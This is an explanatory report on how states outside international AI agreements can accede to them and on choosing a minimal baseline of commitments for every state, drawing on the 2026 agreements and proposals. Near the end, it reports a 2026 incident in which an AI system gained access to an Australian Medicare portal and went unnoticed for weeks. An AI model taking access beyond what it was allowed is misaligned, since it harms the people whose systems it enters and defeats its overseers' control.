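# How states outside an international AI agreement can join it, and how a short list of commitments for every state can be kept separate from membership

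## What joining an international agreement means, and why outside states matter for AI

International agreements are commitments that governments make to one another, usually in writing. Some are treaties, which create duties under international law, and others are political declarations, which mostly do not. Nearly all begin with a limited group of states, and the states outside it must then decide whether to join on terms that others wrote.

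Agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) have begun in the same way. Outside states matter because people can train, copy or misuse an AI model in a state that has made no commitments, and the harm can occur in any country. An agreement therefore needs a way for other states to become full members, with all the duties and a vote. It probably also needs a baseline, a short list of commitments that every state is asked to accept, member or not.

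### How a treaty comes to bind a state

Imagine that twelve governments negotiate a treaty on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Each government promises to keep a register of large training runs and to report serious accidents to the others. A thirteenth state, Kestria, takes no part. It has cheap electricity and several data centres that foreign companies rent, but no important AI developer of its own, and nobody thought to invite it. Two years later, its government wants to join.

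The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a treaty about how states make treaties, contains most of the rules for what happens next. According to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide*, these rules grew out of long practice and are customary international law, so they matter even to a state that never joined the convention.

The twelve states first adopt a text. At an international conference, this takes a two-thirds vote unless the states choose another rule by the same majority. Adoption settles the wording but does not bind any state. Even so, Kestria loses the most by being absent at this stage, because a state that joins later must accept the text largely as written.

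The next step is signature, and people often overestimate its effect. In some treaties, mostly routine ones between two states, signing is enough to bind a state. In larger treaties, signature is normally subject to ratification, so a signatory has shown that it intends to continue, but the treaty's main duties do not yet apply to it. In the meantime, until it makes clear that it will not become a party, it has only a limited duty to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. A signatory of the frontier-model treaty could therefore probably leave its register empty for years, but it would have a harder time defending a new law that guaranteed secrecy to any developer trying to avoid the register.

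A state that has signed a treaty confirms its consent by ratifying it. The interval between signing and ratifying gives the government time to win approval at home and pass the laws that the treaty requires. The state then deposits a document with the treaty's depositary, which for a treaty with many parties is usually an international organisation or the UN Secretary-General.

A state that has consented to be bound by a treaty becomes a party only once the treaty is in force for it. Treaties typically require a fixed number of ratifications before they enter into force, and sometimes ratification by a certain category of state. If a treaty sets no conditions, every negotiating state must consent first. An AI treaty could require ratification by all the states that host the leading developers. Other states would then not be bound before those hosts had joined, but any one host could keep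 the treaty from entering into force. Negotiating states that want to start sooner can agree to apply all or part of a treaty provisionally.

Because Kestria did not sign the treaty, it would join by accession, a single step with the same legal effect as ratification. The *Glossary of select depositary terms*, published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which is a depositary of treaties, explains that accession is possible only if the treaty provides for it or all the parties later agree to it. If the twelve wrote two years ago that any state may accede, Kestria can join by filing a document. If they wrote a closed list of eligible states without Kestria, or did not address accession, any one party can keep Kestria out. Negotiators can avoid this veto by including a clause that lets any state accede, which takes only a sentence or two.

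The date of joining also affects a state's obligations. Unless the parties intended otherwise, a treaty does not cover acts that were over before it took effect for that state. Kestria would have no obligations for a training run that finished the year before, but a model still running in its data centres is arguably a continuing situation, which the treaty would cover. If the parties have amended the treaty before Kestria joins, Kestria joins the amended version, but the old version still governs its dealings with any party that never accepted the amendment. Because negotiators may want to revise technical thresholds for AI every year or two, a late joiner could be bound by several versions at once.

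### Treaty, organisation or declaration

Governments create most international organisations by treaty, so a state that joins one goes through the steps just described. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that 29 states signed the founding agreement of the China-led World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2026. Those states are at the start of this process. An organisation's own rules also apply, and may require a vote on each applicant. A state joining an organisation also has less room to bargain than one joining an ordinary treaty. A state that joins an ordinary treaty may attach a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes certain provisions for that state, unless the treaty forbids it or the reservation is incompatible with the treaty's purpose. If the treaty founds an organisation, the organisation's competent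 body must also accept the reservation, unless the treaty sets another rule.

Endorsing a declaration is much quicker than joining a treaty, since it usually requires neither ratification nor the consent of earlier endorsers. The New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact, from a February 2026 summit, had 88 endorsers on 21 February. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined within days, according to Eastern Mirror's *The number of countries and international organisations joining the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). India's electronics ministry called all 91 "signatories", so they could be confused with the signatories of a treaty, who have an interim duty.

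A document's title does not settle its legal force either. That depends on whether the states intended to bind themselves, which can be hard to establish. The United Nations Treaty Collection notes that governments often choose the word "declaration" to avoid binding duties, as with the Rio Declaration of 1992, yet the 1984 Joint Declaration between the United Kingdom and China on Hong Kong is a treaty. Kestria could endorse a typical declaration without having to change how its data centres run.

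### What a state owes if it stays out

Suppose Kestria weighs all this and does nothing. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no obligations or rights for a third state (one that is not a party) without its consent. *Article 34*, a scholarly commentary, derives this rule from the sovereignty and independence of states. The rule is not absolute, since a third state can accept a particular duty in writing, and a treaty rule can become binding on outsiders as customary law.

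A company could train an unregistered model in Kestria without Kestria breaking any promise under the treaty. But Kestria has no claim to the accident reports that the twelve parties send one another.

### Hosting, copying and open weights

Kestria matters to an AI agreement because compute (the computing capacity that developers use to train and run models) can move between countries, and so can the models themselves. For now, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the development of advanced models as concentrated in a small number of countries. Compute is concentrated too. According to Tanner and colleagues, the UN's scientific panel on AI reported in July 2026 that the United States has roughly 75% and China roughly 15% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. An agreement among a handful of states could therefore govern who trains the very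 largest models this year, but it would not contain the risks for long.

Unless the parties intend otherwise, a treaty binds each of them in respect of its own territory. A company that dislikes the register at home can therefore rent data-centre capacity in Kestria, and a stricter agreement gives it more reason to do so. About a tenth of the large-scale capacity in the panel's figures is already outside the two leading countries, and Stanford HAI notes that more governments are pursuing "sovereign" AI strategies. The parties can respond by applying their rules to their companies' operations abroad, or by restricting exports of advanced chips, as the United States, Japan and the Netherlands have done towards China. Both measures depend on the parties being able to regulate the companies that rent capacity in Kestria or the firms that supply it. It is unknown how many developers would relocate,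 since no treaty strict enough to drive them out is in force.

Copying is harder to contain. A trained model is a file of numbers, its parameters or "weights", and whoever obtains the file can run the model without repeating the training. Inspectors in the original data centre would not see what happens to a stolen copy in Kestria. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argues that national regulation may be ineffective even inside the state that regulates, because AI products can be accessed across borders and the effects of misuse and accidents can cross them too. It also cites estimates that the compute cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $1 million in four years. The estimates are old by the standards of the field,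 and the pace may have changed. The falling cost still matters for treaty design because, even if very few states can ever train the most advanced models, a growing number can train models that match earlier ones.

Nobody has to steal an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the parameters for anyone to download. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months, which is less time than most parliaments take to ratify a treaty. An agreement that covered only closed frontier models would therefore give its parties a short lead over everyone else, at least on the general abilities that such comparisons measure. Using a model on a large scale still takes a lot of hardware, which offers some protection.

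The developers of the strongest open-weight models are also based in a few states, so a rule on release could bind them at the source, but only if all of those states accepted it. China's public position gives little reason to expect that it would. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* summarises a Chinese institute's view that the worldwide availability of the Qwen and DeepSeek models, free of geopolitical conditions, is a merit of the Chinese approach. Kestria might well agree with the institute, since free models may be the best ones it can afford.

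### How many states are outside

The best-known measure of exclusion dates from 2024. A UN advisory body examined seven AI initiatives from outside the UN system for the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). It found that 118 states took part in none of them, while seven states (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) took part in all. Another 21 took part in exactly one. The absent states were very unevenly spread across the UN's regional groups:

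| UN regional group | States in none of the seven initiatives |
|---|---|
| Western European and Others | 0 of 29 |
| Eastern European | 1 of 23 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 25 of 33 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 44 of 54 |
| African | 48 of 54 |

The figure of 118 is a poor guide to which states have accepted any AI norms. It reflects which states took part when those with advanced AI industries drafted their principles. The United Nations advisory body called the participants "parties", but it mostly counted governments that had endorsed political texts. Only one of the seven entries concerned a binding treaty, the Council of Europe's AI convention, and for that it counted the drafting group. Two others were texts of the G7 and the G20, groups that a state cannot apply to join. The body also left out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions. Including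 them would have sharply reduced the number.

The World Economic Forum's *The UN has moved to close the gap in AI governance* (2025) still relied on the UN's count in October 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated the count since. Attendance has broadened. All 193 UN members had a place at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, and the organisers promised developing countries full standing rather than observer status, as IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reported. But the General Assembly has so far mandated only one further session, and a dialogue imposes no duties. Some of the New Delhi Declaration's 91 endorsers are organisations, so at least 102 UN members remain outside it. Companies now attend many of these meetings too, but the missing governments are still needed because, as Natorski (2025) argues in *Multilateralism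 in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, states keep the decisive say in negotiating and carrying out even non-binding commitments.

Many governments outside an agreement are asking for rules on AI, though not necessarily the rules its members have in mind. At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, Türkiye's president called for a UN convention on AI. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Pakistan supported calls to slow frontier development but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". In the consultations before the Geneva dialogue, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. An accession clause alone is unlikely to persuade a government with those priorities to join.

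### The design problem

Few states will join a full agreement on frontier AI, with inspections and limits on training, for some time, and the most important states may be among those that refuse. Chatham House, the London policy institute, considers enforceable agreements politically untenable for both leading powers at present. It argues that the United States has no incentive to accept treaty limits on an industry it can regulate at home, and that China cannot accept verification that gives third parties access to confidential weights and training processes. An accession procedure for smaller states would not make up for the absence of these two.

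Some duties lose much of their value unless many states accept them, because unregistered data centres, stolen model weights and misused open models can appear in any country. These duties have to be light enough that a government that took no part in the negotiations and mainly wants access to the technology will accept them.

The difficulty is how to link the short list to membership. International law already has forms for this, such as the optional protocol, which states ratify separately from the main treaty. It lets some parties go further than the rest, and the United Nations Treaty Collection describes it as creating a "two-tier system". But the legal form does not solve the problem of incentives. If Kestria can have most of the benefits by accepting the short list, it has little reason to become a full member, but if the twelve offer the list only as a first step towards membership,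 Kestria may turn down both.

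## How a state can join the AI agreements that exist in 2026

In late November 2026, a government in Kestria's position could consider one binding treaty, one new international organisation, a partnership run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a UN forum and several declarations. None of them limits how anyone trains a frontier model, but their joining rules can still help someone design a stricter agreement. The rules show what governments have recently accepted for AI and how quickly a state that missed the negotiations can join.

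### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. Its Framework Convention on AI opened for signature in September 2024 and is the first binding international treaty on the subject. Each party must make sure its public authorities use AI consistently with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

A state can join the convention in two ways. Article 30 lets Council of Europe member states, the European Union and the non-member states that took part in the drafting sign the convention and then ratify it. They need no one's permission to do so, and Albania signed in June 2026. Under the same article, five signatories must ratify the convention before it can enter into force, including at least three Council of Europe members. It then takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have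 passed.

Kestria took no part in the drafting, so it falls under Article 31. The Committee of Ministers, in which the Council of Europe's member governments sit, may invite such a state to accede only after the convention has entered into force. Every existing party must first consent, so any one of them can keep Kestria out. The committee must then approve the invitation by two-thirds of the votes cast and a majority of all its members, and each party with a seat on the committee must vote in favour.

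If the fifth ratification arrived on 10 January 2027, the convention would take effect on 1 May. If the committee then invited Kestria over the summer and Kestria acceded on 10 September, it would become a party on 1 January 2028, almost a year after the fifth ratification.

Even that timetable is optimistic. The European Union ratified on 15 May 2026, as the Council of Europe announced. In late October, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories and no other ratification. A commentary by Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, counts no ratifications, but it overlooks the EU's. Four more signatories must ratify, including at least three Council of Europe members. No EU member state has signed in its own name, so for now those three would have to come from fifteen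 other European signatories, such as Norway, Ukraine and the United Kingdom.

Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian article on the delay, offers two explanations. The first is that approval at home takes time. The second is that governments may have a political motive for waiting. A signatory can already take credit for supporting the first binding AI treaty, while entry into force would start the work of a Conference of the Parties that interprets the convention and follows how states carry it out. The political explanation is hard to test, since few governments would give it themselves. Under either explanation, the delay harms the states that cannot sign.

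This result is awkward because the drafters wanted many parties. According to *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), the European Commission and many EU member states thought broad participation mattered more than an ambitious text that few countries would accept. The United States, backed by Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, also pressed for flexibility, especially about private companies.

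Article 3 contains the compromise on companies. A party must apply the convention to its public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For all other private activity, it must "address risks and impacts", either by applying the convention's main chapters to companies directly or by taking "other appropriate measures" that fit the treaty's purpose. Each state declares its choice when it signs or ratifies, and may change the declaration at any time. The EU and Norway chose direct application, which the EU will carry out through its AI Act. Ukraine chose other measures. The remaining signatories have not yet declared a choice.

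The choice allowed the United States to sign while Congress was still debating whether to regulate AI companies at all. Campaign groups such as Access Now and AlgorithmWatch warned that such concessions would reduce the treaty to a statement of principles. Hoxtell expects the exemptions for most private activity and for national security to limit its effect. So far, five states outside Europe (Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay) have signed, but none has ratified.

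Kestria would take on fairly light duties. The *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (Council of the European Union, 2024) requires a first report within two years of joining. Parties outside the Council of Europe must also help pay for the Conference of the Parties, in an amount each agrees with the Committee of Ministers. In return, Kestria would get a seat in the conference and share in the exchange of information about significant AI risks. But the convention doesn't cover national defence or, except for some testing, research on systems not yet available for use. A company could therefore train a frontier model in Kestria's data centres with most of the work outside the convention.

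While Kestria waits, the parties may help it act in line with the convention and include it in exchanges of information. Article 25 encourages them to do both for other states, but gives those states no right to either.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The China-led World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) has much easier terms. Magliveras explains that Article 10 of its founding agreement opens membership to all states without stating criteria, and that the organisation's Council approves applications. The Council is made up of the member states and takes the organisation's decisions. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* reports that the Council can grant observer status to any non-member state or intergovernmental organisation.

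The first signatories did not need the Council's approval, because there was no Council yet. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026) describes the 29 states that signed in Shanghai on 16 July as founding members. Eight more (Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam) signed on 30 and 31 July, most of them through their ambassadors in Beijing, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November, 38 states had signed. All of them are signatories for now, although press accounts often call them members.

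The agreement enters into force after three ratifications, and it is unclear whether that has happened. China's legislature approved it first, as EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported on 10 November. Russia's government accepted it about a week later, and Vesti.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* adds that the foreign ministry still had to notify China, the depositary. None of the reports from November mentions a third ratification. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* says the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree and may have confused the two.

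WAICO is therefore probably not yet in force, though its signatories have begun to meet. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* describes a first summit in Beijing, where Iran made this proposal. Signatories can discuss such plans before entry into force, but the Council cannot yet vote on them or on an application from Kestria.

### How many votes admit a new member to WAICO

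Once the agreement is in force, the Council will try to decide by consensus. If that fails, it can vote, as long as at least two-thirds of all members attend. A proposal passes if two-thirds of the members "present and voting" support it. Applications for membership presumably follow the same rule.

With 29 members, a decision can pass with as few as 14 votes. The quorum is two-thirds of the members, or 19.3, so at least 20 must attend. If exactly 20 attend, two-thirds of them is 13.3, so 14 must vote in favour.

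| Members | Quorum | Votes needed if only the quorum attends | Votes needed if every member attends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

Magliveras rounds down, so he gets 13 votes for 29 members and one vote for three members. The figures in the table assume that every member present votes. Many organisations treat members that abstain as not voting, and if WAICO's rules of procedure do the same, fewer votes would be needed. With 38 members, 26 of them present and eight of those abstaining, 12 votes would be enough.

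This rule is much easier for an applicant to meet than the Council of Europe's. Fewer than half of the 38 members could admit Kestria if attendance were low, and no single member, including China, could block it. At a full session, blocking it would take 13 votes against.

In its first months, the organisation could have only three members, and Magliveras worries that it would then be a bilateral arrangement in practice. If China and Russia are two of the first three, they can together outvote the third on everything, including the rules of procedure, the scale of contributions and the first applications. A signatory that cares about those decisions has good reason to ratify early. The low threshold also has an advantage, as the Council of Europe's convention shows, because three willing states are enough to get started.

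A new member of WAICO accepts almost no duties about how it governs AI. It pays an annual contribution, which the Council bases on the contribution classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for postal services. The Council may adjust the amount for a state's level of development. The member gets a vote, training, joint research and access to a platform that matches states that need AI technology with states that can supply it. These benefits are close to what governments outside the existing agreements have been asking for. It is unknown how much WAICO will deliver, and SESEC does not settle whether WAICO's openness will produce real pluralism or spread Chinese-led standards.

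### The OECD's partnership and principles

The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) began in 2020 with fifteen founding members and partnered with the OECD in 2024. Its members are now 46 countries and the European Union. It produces research and policy advice. A state can join without its parliament ratifying a treaty, but joining is harder than that suggests.

According to the OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*, an applicant must meet three conditions and continue to meet them after joining. It must adhere to the OECD's Recommendation on AI, which contains the OECD AI Principles, show that it actively promotes responsible AI grounded in human rights at home and abroad, and be able to nominate experts who know enough about AI to contribute to GPAI's work. Membership costs €20,000 a year.

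A state starts by emailing the secretariat. After a preliminary check, it may receive an application form, and the members may invite it to meetings while they consider its case. They decide by consensus, so one objection is enough to stop an application. A successful applicant exchanges letters with the OECD and then takes part as an equal member, with a say in the work programme and in later admissions. Organisations such as businesses, trade unions and international bodies can attend the main working meetings as observers without a vote.

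Kestria would find the third condition the hardest to meet. A state with rented data centres and no AI developer may have few specialists to spare, and those it has may be busy with its own regulation. The condition keeps the partnership's expert groups useful, but it also screens out governments that would join to gain expertise, which are the governments WAICO is aimed at.

Adhering to the OECD AI Principles is a separate, smaller step. Hoxtell notes that by 2024 all 38 OECD members, ten non-members and the European Union had adopted them. The principles are voluntary, and a state can adhere to them without joining either the OECD or GPAI, but any state that wants to go further must accept them first. Of the arrangements in force today, this one comes closest to a baseline separate from membership. However, the principles are too general to show whether the same structure would work for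 commitments that require a government to give something up.

### The UN dialogue and the open declarations

Like every UN member, Kestria already has a place in the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, without an application or a vote. The General Assembly set the terms in Resolution 79/325 of August 2025. The trade-off for such easy entry is that the dialogue cannot produce binding rules, as Magliveras points out.

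Joining a declaration takes a little more, since a government has to put its name to a text. In September 2026, Finland's president issued a statement calling for stronger international oversight of the most powerful AI systems. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) lists the Netherlands among the statement's 21 supporters and reports that the United States and China were not among them.

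The February 2026 declaration on military AI suggests that states may not join an agreement even when joining is easy. Of the 85 states at the summit in Spain, 35 signed, according to Asia Financial. The United States and China did not. The declaration's 20 principles are nonbinding and include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons. About 60 states, including the United States, had endorsed a more modest text at the earlier summits.

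Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said that some governments were uncomfortable with endorsing more concrete policies. If so, more specific wording means fewer signatures, even when nobody can enforce it. But several delegates blamed tensions between the United States and its European allies, and the Dutch defence minister described a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments hesitate to restrict themselves while their adversaries do not. One summit is too little evidence to separate these causes.

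### States in more than one group

None of these arrangements requires a state to stay out of the others, and a few states take part in more than one. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia are members of GPAI and have signed WAICO's founding agreement. Georgia has signed both WAICO's agreement and the Council of Europe's convention. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa have also signed WAICO's agreement, but they are not members of GPAI and have not signed the convention.

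Belonging to both groups is a small burden as long as the duties are so light. A state pays two sets of contributions and sends officials to twice as many meetings, but the two groups' rules do not conflict. This could change if one group began to restrict the supply of chips or models to the other's members.

There are early signs of such a division. In November 2026, the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, which aims to protect the technologies and supply chains behind advanced AI. News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) lists the partners as Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. None of the ten is among the 37 states that had signed WAICO's agreement by the end of July, though eight are in GPAI. UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC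 summit* reported the same month that China had invited the United States to join WAICO.

The table compares the ways in for a state that, like Kestria, took no part in the negotiations.

| Arrangement | Who may join | Who decides | What the newcomer accepts | What it gets | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Any state, by invitation, after entry into force | Committee of Ministers, with the consent of every party | Binding duties on public bodies, a choice of approach to companies, reports, a share of the costs | Seat in the Conference of the Parties, exchange of information | Not in force on the latest count: 21 signatories, one ratification (EU) |
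| WAICO, member | Any state | Council, by consensus or two-thirds of those present and voting | Annual contribution, very few duties on AI | Vote, training, joint projects | 38 signatories, approvals by China and Russia, probably not in force |
| WAICO, observer | Any non-member state | Council | No membership duties | Observer status, with details left to the Council | Available once the Council exists |
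| GPAI | Any state that meets three conditions | Existing members, by consensus | OECD AI Principles, €20,000 a year, experts | Equal say in the work programme and admissions | Operating, with 46 countries and the EU |
| OECD AI Principles | OECD members and non-members | The OECD, at a non-member's request | Voluntary principles | Recognition, and one of the conditions for GPAI | 48 countries and the EU by 2024 |
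| UN Global Dialogue | Every UN member | Nobody, as all have a place | No commitments | A voice in the discussion | First session held in July 2026 |
| Statement issued by Finland's president | Governments that support the text | Each government for itself | Political support for stronger oversight | A place on the list | 21 countries |
| Military AI declaration | Governments that support the text | Each government for itself | 20 non-binding principles | A place on the list | 35 of the 85 states at the summit |

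## Choosing the few commitments that every state should accept

The AI agreements of 2026 offer little guidance on what a baseline should contain, and a baseline for frontier AI would have to commit governments to more than the OECD's principles do. If more specific texts attract fewer signatures, as the declaration on military AI suggests, the drafters can include only a few commitments and need a test for choosing them.

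### Which duties need every state

In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett classifies global public goods by how different states' efforts combine to provide them. These goods benefit every country, including those that don't help provide them.

Some goods depend on a single best effort. If one country deflects an asteroid, everyone is safe, even if no other country helps. Limiting climate change depends on the sum of efforts, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from. Eradicating smallpox depended on the weakest contributor, because the disease could have spread again from any country where it survived.

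Suppose each of the twelve parties to the frontier-model treaty makes an effort of 9 out of 10, while Kestria makes an effort of 1. The table shows what changes if Kestria raises its effort to 9.

| What the good depends on | Protection with Kestria at 1 | Protection with Kestria at 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Best single effort | 9 | 9 |
| Sum of efforts | 109 | 117 |
| Weakest effort | 1 | 9 |

Kestria makes no difference to a good that depends on the best effort by any one state. It adds about 7% to a good that depends on the sum of all states' efforts, and it decides the result for a good that depends on the weakest effort. Only this last kind of good strictly needs every state to take part.

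All three kinds exist in AI. If one institute finds a reliable test for dangerous capabilities and publishes it, every government can use it, so the baseline doesn't need to require states to fund such research. Training for officials depends more on the total of what states contribute. A limit on dangerous development depends on the weakest contributor, because a developer can avoid it by finding one state willing to host the work.

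Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) roughly estimate how much time a pause in AI development would gain in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US organisation that wants governments to halt development towards AI far more capable than humans. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably gain a couple of years. These are guesses from 2025, but the reasoning doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

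Few duties fit Barrett's categories perfectly. Kestria's effort matters only if someone could use its territory to cause harm, and most states do not yet have the hardware for the largest training runs. A rule about those runs could work for now without these states. But there is a good reason to ask every state early, because a state with no large data centres gives up almost nothing by accepting the rule, while a state that has already attracted them has an industry to defend.

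### Three more conditions

Even if a duty needs every state's participation to work, it belongs in the baseline only if poor states can afford it, other states can check compliance, and it does not presuppose one political system.

Many proposals would cost too much to require of every state because they rely on national AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports that in early 2025 the United Kingdom, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada had such an institute or something similar. Most developing countries lack even a dedicated AI regulator (Stauffacher, *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, 2026). A duty to evaluate frontier models would therefore exclude most of the states that the baseline is meant to reach. Richer states could pay for some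 of the work, as they did in the smallpox campaign, but the list would then depend on their continued funding.

Many attractive commitments fail the condition that other governments can check them. A promise to keep AI under human control, for example, gives other governments nothing to look for. A promise not to pursue superintelligence is also hard to check, since it depends on what a developer intends. Scher and colleagues address this in their draft by treating any development that exceeds the agreed limits without permission as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer says. Inspectors then need to examine only a project's size and methods.

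Some duties that are normal in a liberal democracy would be very hard for other governments to accept. For instance, a government that promises to protect whistleblowers from retaliation needs courts that can rule against powerful employers and the government itself. Stauffacher suggests defining duties by what a system can do, so that they apply equally to American, Chinese, European and open models. However, a neutral list will leave out some of the worst uses of AI, including surveillance of political opponents. People who care most about these uses may reasonably question the list's value. The best answer is probably that willing states can address these uses in a human rights convention, since the baseline also has to include states that would not agree to such terms.

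### What the published proposals ask of states

Two recent government texts contain possible baseline items. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) contains the full September statement. The statement calls on governments to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. It also calls on UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI reaches certain capability thresholds. The statement is not binding and sets no thresholds, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes.

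France and the United Kingdom did not sign the September statement at its launch, but they signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) on 9 November, along with seven other governments and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publishing their non-sensitive findings in a standard format. Policymakers promise confidential channels for whistleblowers, and developers promise to be able to shut down models within their control. The United States and China did not sign this declaration either.

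Researchers have proposed much stricter duties. The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues recommend would require audits of models above a compute threshold and oblige states to pause the development of any model that the safety institutes judge unacceptably risky. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), published by a Canadian think tank, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), proposes a general convention with separate protocols. The safety protocol would sort AI systems into four levels of risk. States could regulate systems at the lowest level as they liked, and systems at the second would need a licence based on common standards. Only an international laboratory could develop systems at the third level, and nobody could develop those at the highest until adequate safety measures existed.

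Stauffacher's paper, from the Geneva-based ICT4Peace Foundation, comes closest to the idea of a short list. He takes his model from banking. After the crisis of 2008, governments agreed on common standards for the few banks whose failure would endanger the global system, and left the rest of banking regulation to each country. For AI, he proposes three layers:

- a binding core on loss of control and on biological, cyber or military misuse, limited to the most powerful systems;
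- voluntary technical cooperation, including common formats for incident reports;
- national discretion over everything else.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign that began in September 2025, asks governments to agree on clear and verifiable prohibitions by the end of 2026 but does not specify them. Charbel-Raphael Segerie, one of its organisers, says the exact wording has to come from a dedicated negotiation. According to CoinGeek, the campaign has offered some examples without endorsing them, and these show why the wording is difficult. A ban on releasing uncontrolled cyber-offensive agents would suit a baseline fairly well. A ban on AI for mass surveillance would meet resistance from governments that rely on it. Only a few states could break a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons, and outsiders could hardly check whether they had.

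| Proposal | What it asks of states | Which states it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Stauffacher | Binding rules on extreme risks from the most powerful systems, with voluntary incident formats | All states, with access to AI as part of the bargain |
| President of the Republic of Finland | Common standards, shared incident reports, work towards a possible institution | Any government that endorses it |
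| Government.nl (Paris Declaration) | Common evaluation methods, clear liability, whistleblower channels, better sharing of incident information | Nine governments so far, with nine companies |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Audits, a duty to pause dangerous development, reports from cloud providers, checks on the chip supply chain | The United States and China must be parties |
| Scher and colleagues | No development of superintelligence on their territory, limits on training and research | Ideally all states, led by the United States and China |
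| Cass-Beggs and colleagues | No unacceptably dangerous AI under their control, common standards, cooperation with verification | A core group at first, later every state |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines | Verifiable prohibitions, still to be chosen | All governments |

Most of these proposals include some form of incident reporting or control over compute, so both are natural candidates for the baseline. But none of the proposals is quite a baseline in the sense used here. The three research papers with treaty designs mostly describe the duties of parties, which are too heavy for a state unwilling to join. The statements are light enough, but they commit governments to little that anyone could check.

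There is also an objection to negotiating any worldwide list. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argues that a global agreement would take years, during which companies could carry on as before, and that the European Union and the United States could already hold the leading developers liable under existing laws. Relying on existing laws would probably be quicker for those developers, but it would do much less about a company in Kestria with few assets or customers in either place. His objection is still a good reason to prefer duties that need no new institution.

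### Notifying an affected state

A case from 2026 shows how a serious incident can remain unknown to the country it affects. On 18 June, an AI system gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The system's developer found out in August. Australia's government learned of it on 10 September, 84 days after it happened.

The developer found out at some point in August, after 44 to 74 days, and Australia found out 10 to 40 days later. A rule giving the developer three days to report would have shortened the second delay to three days but left the first unchanged. Even with perfect compliance, Australia would have waited at least 47 days, so notification cannot replace monitoring by the developer.

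A duty to warn other states also has a gap, because a government can pass on only what it knows, and the developer usually knows first. Each state would therefore have to require companies on its territory to report serious incidents to it promptly, and then warn the affected state. Otherwise, a government could comply without warning anyone, because no company had told it about the incident.

Notification only partly fits Barrett's category of goods that depend on the weakest contributor. If Kestria stays silent about one incident, Japan can still warn Australia about a different one. But the victim of a particular incident depends entirely on a warning from the state where it began. Nobody knows in advance which state that will be, so the duty to notify is worth much more if every state accepts it.

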